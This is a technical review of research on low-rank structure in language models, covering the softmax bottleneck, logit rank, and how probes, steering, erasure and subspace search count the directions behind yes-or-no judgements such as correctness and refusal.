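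A narrow head can also make some rankings of the classes impossible. With four classes and two features, at most 12 of the 24 rankings can occur, according to *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022). Training determines which ones can occur.

Grivas and colleagues looked for tokens that can never have the largest logit. For each token, they started with a feature vector equal to the token's row of W. If another token had a larger logit, they reflected the vector across the boundary between the two tokens and tried again, up to 2,500 times. If this failed, they used linear programming, which either finds a feature vector that gives the token the largest logit or proves that there is none. They assumed that every feature stays between −100 and 100.

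Grivas and colleagues searched seven language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, for tokens that can never get the highest score, whatever the input. They found none, and the search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had at least one such token, and all 13 came from a single collection of 32 models with 512 features each. Most of the tokens were single characters, and only two were word stems, both rare. Grivas and colleagues therefore don't expect the tokens to affect translation quality.

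A narrow head isn't enough to prevent a token from ever scoring highest, since some of the unaffected translation models had only 256 features. With random weights and 10,000 classes, Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens once there are more than about 30 features. A token's row is inside the convex hull of the other rows only if it doesn't extend beyond them in any direction, and this becomes rarer as the number of features grows.

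The language models in the study are now old, but newer theory also suggests that the top token isn't the main problem. Godey and Artzi prove that with only two features, suitable weights can give the most likely token the right probability to any accuracy, whatever the vocabulary size K. The regular polygon that holds ten classes in a plane can also hold 100,000 tokens, one at each corner, and each token still scores highest when the feature vector points towards its corner. Lengthening the vector in that direction raises the token's probability smoothly from 1/K towards one.

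Two features are still impractical. The corners are only 0.0036° apart, so if the rows of W have length one, the feature vector needs a length of about 500 million to put the top logit one above its neighbours. The second most likely token would also always be a neighbour of the top one. Basri and Jacobs (2026) give a more useful guarantee in *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*. Their bounds show that even a random W can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens, and they question whether the bottleneck significantly limits language models.

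### What a narrow head costs

There is also evidence against the hypothesis that language has a high rank. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took about 84,000 strings from the training data of Pythia, a family of open language models, and recorded how often each token followed each string. Izzo then fitted a table of logits with rank 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Rank was the only constraint on the table, since no network had to compute the features from the text.

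The fitted table matched the recorded frequencies far better than any of the trained Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, so the width of the head explains little of the models' error on these strings. But a trained model has to make predictions in vastly more contexts, and Izzo leaves open whether the fit would remain as good with more strings. Strings with only one recorded continuation are also easy to fit, because the table only has to put the right token first.

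Godey and Artzi argue that a narrow head hurts a model mainly during training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, p minus the target distribution, is a list of K numbers. Backpropagation multiplies it by Wᵀ, so only d numbers reach the earlier layers. In five families of language models, the part of the gradient that Wᵀ sends to zero had 95–99% of the full gradient's length.

The surviving part has about 14–31% of the gradient's full length, rather than 1–5%, because the lengths of perpendicular parts combine by Pythagoras's theorem. A gradient in a random direction would keep about 29% of its length in a model with 49,152 tokens and 4,096 features. The lost part corresponds to changes in the logits that no change in the features could produce while W stays fixed, so the earlier layers still get the correct gradient for the changes they can make.

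The training experiments are stronger evidence that restricting the head's rank makes a model worse. Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about two billion parameters with identical earlier layers and head ranks from 32 to 4,096. The model with the highest-rank head reached the final loss of the lowest-rank model about 16 times sooner. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from slower learning and how much from a limit on what the head can express.

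To separate the two, they invented a language in which every sequence repeats a single random token. Two features are enough for this language in principle. A model with 576 features learned it easily with a small vocabulary, but with 131,072 tokens it failed at every learning rate they tried. Some of the difficulty may come from having fewer examples of each token, because the amount of training text was the same for every vocabulary. Each token appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary and about 300 times with the largest.

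*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) later gave models a second output that points to an earlier token in the context and copies it. The final probabilities are a weighted average of those from the two outputs, so the bound of d+1 no longer applies. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with the copying output reached an ordinary model's final loss with about four-fifths of the training. It also did better on tokens that it didn't copy. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the improvement to the second path that the copying output provides for gradients.

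### Scores after whole continuations

The bound of d applies to predictions of one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, asked whether a model's predictions over longer stretches of text also vary in few directions. They built a table called the extended logit matrix, with a row for each of many opening texts (histories) and a block of columns for each of many continuations (futures). Each block has one column per token. The entry for history h, future f and token z is the centred logit of z when the model's input is h followed by f.

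A model has logit rank r if every such table has rank at most r, whichever histories and futures are chosen. Every row is then a weighted sum of at most r basis rows, so r numbers are enough to summarise everything about a history that affects the model's later predictions.

For their main experiments, Golowich and colleagues cut 200-character passages from Wikipedia articles and split each at a random point. They used the first part of some passages as histories and the second part of others as futures. The largest tables had about 10,000 of each. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a complete table of that size would have 10¹³ entries. They reduced this to about five billion by keeping only the 50 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability after each future without a history. Keeping 200 tokens per future, or 50 random ones, gave similar results on smaller tables.

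They tested five trained models with one to seven billion parameters, including one non-transformer, Mamba. They also tried code, mathematics, scientific papers and general web text. In every case, a table of much lower rank approximated the original well. They measured the error as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token distributions from the two tables, for ranks from 5 to 500. The error fell roughly as a power of the rank, and followed a similar curve in tables with as few as a sixteenth of the entries. This consistency is their main reason for expecting the same pattern in tables too large to compute.

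The contexts in these tables are unusual because each joins the start of one passage to the end of another. But the linear relations between the history rows don't seem to depend much on the choice of futures. Golowich and colleagues made nonsense futures by shuffling tokens among the real ones. If a weighted sum of history rows was close to zero for the real futures, it was typically close to zero for the nonsense ones too. Different trained models also shared many of these relations.

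Training creates this low-rank structure. In an untrained one-billion-parameter OLMo model, the singular values fell too slowly for a good low-rank approximation. Early in training, the approximation error for a table of about 4,000 histories and futures dropped sharply. It then rose slowly towards its final value, and Golowich and colleagues don't know why.

### Why the width of the head doesn't explain the result

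A head with one feature can produce an extended matrix of any rank, so having only d features does not guarantee that the extended matrix has a low rank. Suppose the logits for two tokens are always s × (1, −1), where the number s depends on the context. The table of next-token logits then has rank one. Now let s be 1 if the future repeats the history exactly and 0 otherwise. If the same 1,000 texts are used as histories and futures, the values of s form a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, which has rank 1,000.

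The head limits the rank of the columns for any one future to d. But different futures can use different directions, so the rank of the whole table can be as high as d times the number of futures, or the number of histories if that is smaller. In the tables that Golowich and colleagues computed, each future had only 50 columns, far fewer than the number of features, so the head didn't have to restrict the rank. The untrained model supports the same conclusion, since its head was as wide as the trained model's.

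A low logit rank would instead reflect how a model carries information from earlier text to later predictions. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has logit rank at most r exactly when a simple recurrent model with r hidden numbers can reproduce it. For each new token, the recurrent model multiplies its hidden numbers by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, then calculates the next logits as weighted sums of the hidden numbers. The equivalence requires an exact rank, but the language models in the experiments are only approximately low-rank.

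### A spectrum with no natural cutoff

How low is the rank? For OLMo-7b, which has seven billion parameters, the singular values roughly followed a power law:

σᵢ = C × i^(−0.536)

In such a spectrum, the singular value falls by a factor of about 3.4 whenever you go ten times further down the list. No gap separates the large values from the small ones, so there is no natural place to stop counting. The table shows what the usual measures give if the values follow the power law exactly.

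| Measure | 1,000 values | 10,000 values | Infinitely many values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 748 | about 7,100 | no limit |
| Threshold rank at 95% | about 615 | about 5,000 | about 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Threshold rank at 50% | 14 | 32 | about 8,600 |
| Participation ratio | 24 | 35 | 137 |
| Stable rank | 6.0 | 7.3 | 14.5 |

The effective rank and the participation ratio differ by a factor of 31 for 1,000 singular values and about 200 for 10,000. Most of the difference comes from squaring the singular values. With 1,000 values, the first 240 or so make up half the sum, but the first 14 squares make up half the sum of the squares.

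The two measures also respond differently to the size of the table. As the table grows, the sum of the singular values grows without limit, and most of it always comes from the long tail. The effective rank therefore stays roughly proportional to the number of singular values. It is 75% of that number for 1,000 values, 71% for 10,000, and approaches 68% for very large tables, so it mostly reflects how many histories the table contains. The participation ratio levels off because the squared singular values fall as i^(−1.072), just fast enough for their sum to converge.

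The apparent size of training's effect also depends on the measure. The exponent for the untrained OLMo model was about 0.374. With 1,000 values, raising the exponent from 0.374 to 0.536 lowers the effective rank only from 894 to 748, but lowers the participation ratio from 144 to 24.

Golowich and colleagues emphasise that most of the exponents for trained models are slightly above 1/2. Above that value, a fixed rank is enough for any chosen relative error, however large the table, whereas below it the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the table's size. However, with an exponent of 0.536 the relative error falls only as the rank to the power −0.036, so halving the error would take about 230 million times the rank.

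The exponents are also close to 1/2. Golowich and colleagues note in an appendix that the fitted exponent tends to decrease slightly as the table grows, so it could fall below 1/2 for tables much larger than theirs. The power law is also an approximation. The fit left out the largest singular value, and the values near the end of the spectrum fell faster than the law predicts.

### Choosing a rank by its effect on the probabilities

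Singular values measure squared error in the logits, which counts every token equally. If an approximation gets one token's logit wrong by one, the squared error is the same whatever the token's probability. But the KL divergence is about 0.12 if the token's true probability is 0.5, and about 0.0000007 if it is one in a million.

KL divergence is therefore a better basis for choosing a rank than an arbitrary share of a spectrum, because it measures how much the model's predictions change. A researcher can set a limit on the average divergence and use the smallest rank that stays within it. The limit could be, for example, the divergence between two late checkpoints of the same model. The choice of rank still depends on this limit, since the error falls smoothly as the rank rises.

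Golowich and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most half the squared error in the logits. The proof uses the fact that the eigenvalues of the softmax derivative, diag(p) − ppᵀ, never exceed one. A good approximation of the logits therefore guarantees a good approximation of the probabilities, but not the reverse.

KL divergence also doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit being compared. Such shifts can remain even after centring, because Golowich and colleagues centred the logits over the whole vocabulary and then kept 50 tokens per future, so those 50 logits can still rise or fall together. This affects the singular values but not the reported divergences, which depend only on the probabilities of the 50 tokens relative to one another.

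These measurements don't show how well the approximation predicts the rest of the vocabulary, and the average error can be low even when the errors in a few contexts are large. Golowich and colleagues made each approximation by keeping the largest singular values, which minimises the squared error rather than the KL divergence. Another table of the same rank might match the probabilities more closely, so their results could overstate the rank needed.

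### Learning a model from its logits

A second paper by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn a model with approximately low logit rank. The algorithm queries the model for its next-token log-probabilities after texts the algorithm chooses, then constructs a simpler model that generates text with nearly the same distribution. Its running time and number of queries grow polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size and text length.

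The algorithm needs these queries because samples of the model's output aren't enough in the worst case. Even a model of logit rank two can encode the noisy parity problem, in which a learner must work out, from examples with some wrong answers, which bits in a string determine whether the answer is odd or even. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem from random examples.

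Golowich and colleagues measured the error of low-rank approximations to the logits of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens. The average absolute error fell only in proportion to the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take 1,024 times the rank. The theorem requires the error to fall much faster, so it doesn't yet guarantee that the algorithm would work on this model. Because this measure of error gives every token equal weight, it may make the low-rank approximation look worse than a comparison of probabilities would.

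Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. The resulting model had rank 4,000 and wrote short passages that were readable but not always sensible, including one in which an upset baby bear looked down at a newspaper.

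## A yes-or-no judgement inside a language model

When a language model answers "yes" or "no", its last layer uses a single direction in its input features, because the answer depends only on the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no".

The output can depend on more directions in an earlier layer, because later layers combine them nonlinearly. Suppose a layer represents each sentence by two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 if the sentence affirms something and −1 if it denies it, and b is 1 if what it affirms or denies is a fact and −1 if it isn't. "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" has a = −1 and b = −1. A sentence is true exactly when ab = 1, so if later layers multiply a by b to get the output contrast, the output depends on both directions. If all four combinations are equally common, neither number alone gives any information about whether a sentence is true.

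Researchers have used probes, steering, erasure and distributed alignment search to look for the directions that determine a language model's yes-or-no judgement. The number of directions they find varies widely, even for one judgement in one model.

### Probing for correctness

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied how 11 language models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, represent whether an answer is correct. Their main dataset, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They gave each model a question followed by one of its answers and recorded the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, at the last token. They trained a linear probe to predict from this vector whether the answer was correct. At the best layer of each model, the probe's AUC was between 0.80 and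 0.97.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of correct answers that a classifier accepts against the share of incorrect ones it accepts, as the cutoff varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

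A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, as *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) points out. In one experiment, Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. On TruthfulQA this score had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing, while a classifier using the model's activations reached 0.93. On three more ordinary question sets, both were above 0.9. The activations therefore contained information about misconceptions that the model's yes-or-no answers didn't reflect.

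The probes also work less well on answers that the model wrote. On multiple-choice questions, the AUC for Qwen2-7B was 0.957 for answers that Cho and colleagues supplied, but 0.688 for the model's own answers.

### What the "2–8 dimensions" are

To count dimensions, Cho and colleagues used partial least squares (PLS), which picks out directions one at a time according to how strongly they vary with the correct/incorrect label. They trained a probe on the first k directions and measured its AUC on questions not used in training. The table shows four of the 11 models.

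| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.939 |

Every model's AUC peaked between two and eight dimensions. GPT-2's fell 18%, from 0.76 at three dimensions to 0.62 at 32, which erased more than half of its advantage over guessing. The largest model's AUC fell only about 1%.

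However, a linear probe uses only one direction, even when its input has k dimensions. Its score is a weighted sum of the k coordinates, and each coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations, so the score is itself a weighted sum of the activations. The 2–8 dimensions are the size of the space from which training selects that direction.

A larger space can help even if the signal lies along a single direction. Suppose one feature equals s + n and another equals n, where s is 1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, and n is random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Only the first feature varies with the label, so it is the first PLS direction, and its AUC is 0.76. With two dimensions, the probe can use the single direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second feature from the first, cancelling the noise and giving an AUC of 1.

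The fall at higher dimensions comes largely from the small sample size. An extra dimension could never make the best linear probe worse if data were unlimited, but Cho and colleagues had only 640 to 1,280 examples per dataset, so each extra dimension gives the probe more chances to fit chance patterns in the training set. They also attribute the fall to noise, but argue that a signal spread over many directions wouldn't produce it. That doesn't follow, because a signal could be spread so thinly that a thousand examples aren't enough to estimate most of its parts.

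The number of dimensions at which AUC peaks isn't stable either. For Qwen2-7B, it was five in the main experiment. In a repeat of the sweep with a simpler procedure, it was 12 on TruthfulQA and two, three and five on three other question sets. The differences in AUC near a peak are often smaller than the variation between subsets of the data.

### Two centroids, one direction

Cho and colleagues found that an even simpler rule does as well as a trained probe. It averages the activations for correct and incorrect answers separately, then assigns a new answer to the class with the nearer average, or centroid. With only 25 labelled examples, this rule reached an AUC of 0.69 on GPT-2, about 90% of the AUC it reached with all the data.

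The rule depends only on position along the line between the two centroids, as in discriminant analysis with two classes, so it uses one direction and its boundary is flat.

In an eight-dimensional PLS subspace of Qwen2-7B, there is little sign that more than one direction is needed to predict the label. If correctness depended on several directions in a nonlinear way, a classifier with a curved boundary should do better than a linear one. The centroid rule had an AUC of 0.913 and a linear probe had 0.910. A classifier that allowed the two classes to have different shapes, and so a curved boundary, reached 0.921, but all three figures varied by about 0.04 between subsets of the data. Using two or three centroids for each class lowered the AUC to 0.886 and 0.897 respectively.

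The curved classifiers were at a disadvantage, though, because PLS had already discarded any direction that didn't vary with the label. In the example of affirmed and denied facts, neither a nor b varies with truth on its own, so PLS discards both before a curved classifier can multiply them. Cho and colleagues didn't study negation, but they note that earlier work found additional structure there.

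### Steering

Steering tests whether a direction has an effect by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing. Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction at one layer while it answered 617 held-out questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest push towards "correct". The difference between the two pushes was 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than one point for a random direction or one perpendicular to the probe's.

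Across six models, the change ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The smallest effects are weak evidence, because sampling error with 617 questions is about three points. The measure of correctness was also crude, since it counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones.

Steering cannot show how many directions determine the judgement, because the researcher chooses to push along only one. Other directions might have just as much effect. A push can also take the activations well outside their normal range, where the model may respond to a direction it rarely uses.

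### Erasing a label with K classes

In erasure, the researcher removes a direction from the activations and checks whether a probe can still predict the label. For K classes, removing K−1 directions is always enough to prevent any linear classifier from predicting the label.

The proof depends on the class means. A linear classifier's average logits over a class are the logits it gives to the class mean, so if all K means are the same point, every class has the same average logits. Cross-entropy loss is convex in the logits, so replacing each example's logits with their class average never raises the average loss. The classifier therefore does no better than one that ignores its input and always gives the same probabilities. If at least two means differ, some linear classifier does better.

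A projection therefore erases the label if it removes every direction that separates the class means. The means of K classes differ along at most K−1 independent directions, so ten classes need at most nine. If the means span all K−1 dimensions, removing fewer directions can't work, because the projection has to send every difference between means to zero. Two classes have only one difference between means, so removing one direction is always enough.

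This is why successful erasure can't distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one. Suppose that each of eight features equals s plus its own independent noise, and that later layers use all eight. The class means differ only along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Removing that direction makes the means equal, just as removing one direction would if only one feature carried the label.

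Erasure also leaves nonlinear information in place. If a feature is 0 for incorrect answers and 1 or −1 equally often for correct ones, the class means are already equal. No linear classifier can do better than predicting constant probabilities, but a later layer can recover the label by squaring the feature.

Cho and colleagues used RLACE, which searches for the projection that most impairs a linear classifier. Removing one direction lowered the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models they tested. They point out that this doesn't bound the number of directions.

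They also tried iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes the direction it uses, and repeats. After 32 rounds the AUC was still 0.58 for GPT-2 and 0.75 for Qwen2-7B. The two methods disagree because the best direction for a probe is usually not the one that separates the means. In the example with features s + n and n, the best probe uses (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves a quantity proportional to s + 2n, from which a new probe can still partly predict the label. The means differ only in the first feature, and removing that instead leaves only n, which has no information about the label. The number of INLP rounds therefore does not count the independent parts of the signal.

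### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search looks for a k-dimensional subspace that controls an answer. Take a correct example with activations h and an incorrect one with activations h′. The method replaces h with

h + RRᵀ(h′ − h)

where R has k perpendicular columns of length one. This gives the first example the second one's contents within the subspace and leaves everything else alone. Training adjusts R until the swap changes the answer as often as possible.

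If a k-dimensional swap changes every answer, k dimensions are enough for those examples and that definition of success, so k is an upper bound on the number needed. A failure with fewer dimensions doesn't prove that k is the minimum, because training might have missed a smaller subspace that works.

The bound also depends on the data. When the output contrast is ab, some pairs of true and false sentences differ only in a and others only in b, so no single direction works for every pair and the swap must be two-dimensional. If the dataset contained no denials, a would always be 1 and a swap along b would always succeed, so the search would find one dimension even though the model uses two.

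Cho and colleagues ran the search on five models, with k from 1 to 32. The AUC peaked at one dimension for GPT-2-Large, three for Llama-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, and five for GPT-2. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. But the AUC with one dimension was within 0.011 of the peak in all five models. GPT-2's AUC was 0.751, 0.742, 0.741 and 0.762 at one, two, three and five dimensions, so its peak at five looks more like noise than a real need for five dimensions.

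A larger problem with calling this effect causal is that the researchers tested it only on a classifier. According to the paper's appendix, they ran the search on stored activations and checked whether a swap changed the classifier's prediction, but they didn't put the altered activations back into the language model to see whether its answer changed. If the classifier is linear, one dimension must be enough, because swapping the component along its weight vector gives the first example exactly the second one's score.

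The counts for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA show how much depends on the method.

| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Directions in the steering experiment | 1, chosen in advance |
| Directions that RLACE removes to reach chance | 1 |
| Dimensions at the peak of distributed alignment search | 3 |
| Dimensions at the PLS peak, main experiment | 5 |
| Dimensions at the PLS peak, simpler procedure | 12 |
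| Rounds of INLP needed to reach chance | more than 32 |

### A search inside the running model

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, measured the model's own output. Their texts give an object two colours, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." To find the part of the activations that determines which context the model takes the colour from, they trained a subspace of Qwen2.5-3B's activations so that swapping its contents made the model give the colour from the painting.

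On held-out texts, the swap succeeded 88.3% of the time with one dimension, 96.7% with two and 100% with four. A random direction succeeded 58.3% of the time, which is the baseline for comparison. One dimension achieved 72% of the possible improvement over that baseline, and two achieved 92%. The number of dimensions reported therefore depends on the required success rate, and would be two for 95% and four for 100%.

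Over three runs with different random seeds, one dimension succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, with an average of 96%. In two other models, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, one dimension succeeded 100% of the time.

Steele and colleagues also tested whether a subspace trained on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, would control the judgement in others, such as a character's belief or the past. This stricter test required more dimensions. Four worked almost as well as eight, but two did clearly worse in Qwen and Pythia, though not in Falcon3.

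The same experiments show that a failure to steer is weak evidence that a direction doesn't exist. Steering along the difference between the average activations for the two contexts changed the answer 48% of the time. Steering with the same strength along each of twenty random directions changed it between 16% and 58% of the time. The steering results alone would suggest that the model has no compact representation of context, but the search found one.

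### Why other counts range from 1 to 92

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe in Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harmful request, such as employment scams and data theft. The matrix of the 55 weight vectors had a threshold rank of one at 95% in all but one layer. This seems to suggest that the model has a single direction for harmfulness.

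However, the way they trained the probes makes a low number likely. Every probe compared ten harmful prompts with the same ten harmless ones, so all 55 weight vectors should share a component that separates harmful prompts in general from those ten. Suppose this shared component has length 5, and each probe adds its own component of length 1, perpendicular to the shared one and to those of the other probes. One squared singular value is then 1,376 and the other 54 are each 1. The largest is 96% of the total, so the threshold rank is one, although the 55 vectors are linearly independent. Roy and Vetterli's effective rank would be about 21. Subtracting the average weight vector first would raise the threshold rank to 52.

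The shared component here separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, whereas a shared logit shift has no function. A threshold rank of one means that this component is much larger than the differences between kinds of harm, but those differences may still exist and matter.

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. Average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't represent each kind of harm with a single direction. But this procedure is the first round of INLP, and a second probe can succeed even when removing one well-chosen direction would have erased the label. With so few prompts, the new probes might also have picked up differences in style. On two unfamiliar datasets, the original probes' average accuracy was only 0.65.

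In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied how a model decides whether to comply with a request or refuse it. They found the principal directions along which activations varied between instructions to comply and instructions to refuse, and ranked them by their correlation with the decision margin, log P(refuse) − log P(comply). They set the size of the "decision subspace" to two, keeping the two top-ranked directions, and they report that the correlation drops quickly after those. Because the margin is a single number, the best linear prediction of it always uses one direction, which may combine both of theirs.

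At the other extreme, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, found a subspace with 92 of Llama-3-8B's 4,096 dimensions. They gave the model English words with their French or Spanish translations, such as "water → eau", and then a new English word to translate, without naming the language. To control which language the model used, they copied the subspace's contents from a run with French examples into a run with Spanish ones.

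The model then gave the right French word 29.6% of the time, up from almost zero before the change. It scored 73.0% with French examples, so the subspace recovered 40.5% of the difference. Replacing all 4,096 dimensions at the same point recovered only 72.0%, which is the most that any subspace there could be expected to recover. The 92-dimensional subspace recovered about 56% as much. The output followed the new language 65–67% of the time with the subspace and 72% with the full replacement, a much smaller gap.

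The number 92 comes largely from how Tang and colleagues defined the subspace. They calculated the covariance between the activations and a vector for the correct answer word, then kept enough directions to reach 98% of the total squared singular values. The resulting subspace includes directions related to particular words as well as to the choice of language. With a two-valued label, French or Spanish, the covariance would have been a single column, which gives one direction at any threshold.

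A single direction can control which language a model writes in. Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese along one direction, and 99.4% of the characters in its output were Chinese, compared with 2.7% after a push of the same size in a random direction. This test is easier than the translation task, because any Chinese text counts as success. The push was also five times the average distance between English and Chinese activations along that direction, whereas Tang and colleagues inserted values from a real run.

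| Study | Basis of the count | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 95% of the squared singular values of 55 probes | 1 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Number of directions kept by choice | 2 |
| Steele and colleagues | Successful swaps in 97% or 100% of texts | 2 or 4 |
| Tang and colleagues | 98% of the covariance with the answer words | 92 |

Differences in thresholds and criteria could explain most of this spread. For correctness in Qwen2-7B, changing the method while keeping the model, dataset and label the same moved the count from one to more than 32. The four studies also differ in model, layer and task, and choosing a translation isn't a yes-or-no judgement. Nobody has applied all four criteria to the same judgement, so it's unknown how much of the difference between 1 and 92 would remain if someone did.

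### Three kinds of independence

These are counts of independent directions, but "independent" has at least three meanings. Linear independence, which determines a rank, is weaker than orthogonality. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are linearly independent but not orthogonal, because they meet at 45°. An invertible change of coordinates always preserves linear independence but usually doesn't preserve orthogonality.

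Two subspaces are causally independent if changing the contents of one doesn't affect the output that the other controls, and vice versa. Orthogonal directions are not always causally independent. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates along two orthogonal directions, and later layers calculate two outputs, x₁ and x₁x₂. Reversing the sign of x₂ changes only the second output, but reversing the sign of x₁ changes both.

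Directions that aren't orthogonal can also be causally independent. For example, if the outputs are x₁ and x₁ + x₂, a step along (0, 1) changes only the second output and a step along (1, −1) changes only the first, even though the angle between the steps is 135°.

Steele and colleagues found nearly orthogonal subspaces that interfere with each other. They gave models a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour that the model reports and another to change the person it names. In Falcon3, the average cosine between the two was only 0.17, but swapping the colour subspace changed the person 49% of the time, and swapping the person subspace changed the colour 29% of the time. In Qwen, where the average cosine was 0.11, the figures were 0% and 32%, an asymmetry that can't be predicted from the angle between the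 subspaces.

Sharma and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry among categories of request. They measured the overlap between two categories' subspaces as the average squared cosine of the angles between them. They then removed one category's subspace from the activations and recorded the change in the decision margin for another. Some pairs with high overlap had weak effects on each other, and some with low overlap had strong ones. The strong effects at low overlap are less surprising given that they took out the shared decision subspace before measuring overlap but left it in when they intervened, so two categories with little measured overlap could still affect each other through it.

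Perpendicular probes can give related scores. Cho and colleagues found that the correctness directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval, another dataset of correct and incorrect answers, were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08. Yet probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, so they tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. Unrelated scores would have given an AUC of about 0.5. The scores can be related because activations along perpendicular directions can be correlated. For example, if two features always have opposite values, a probe that uses one will rank every example in the reverse order of a probe that uses the other.
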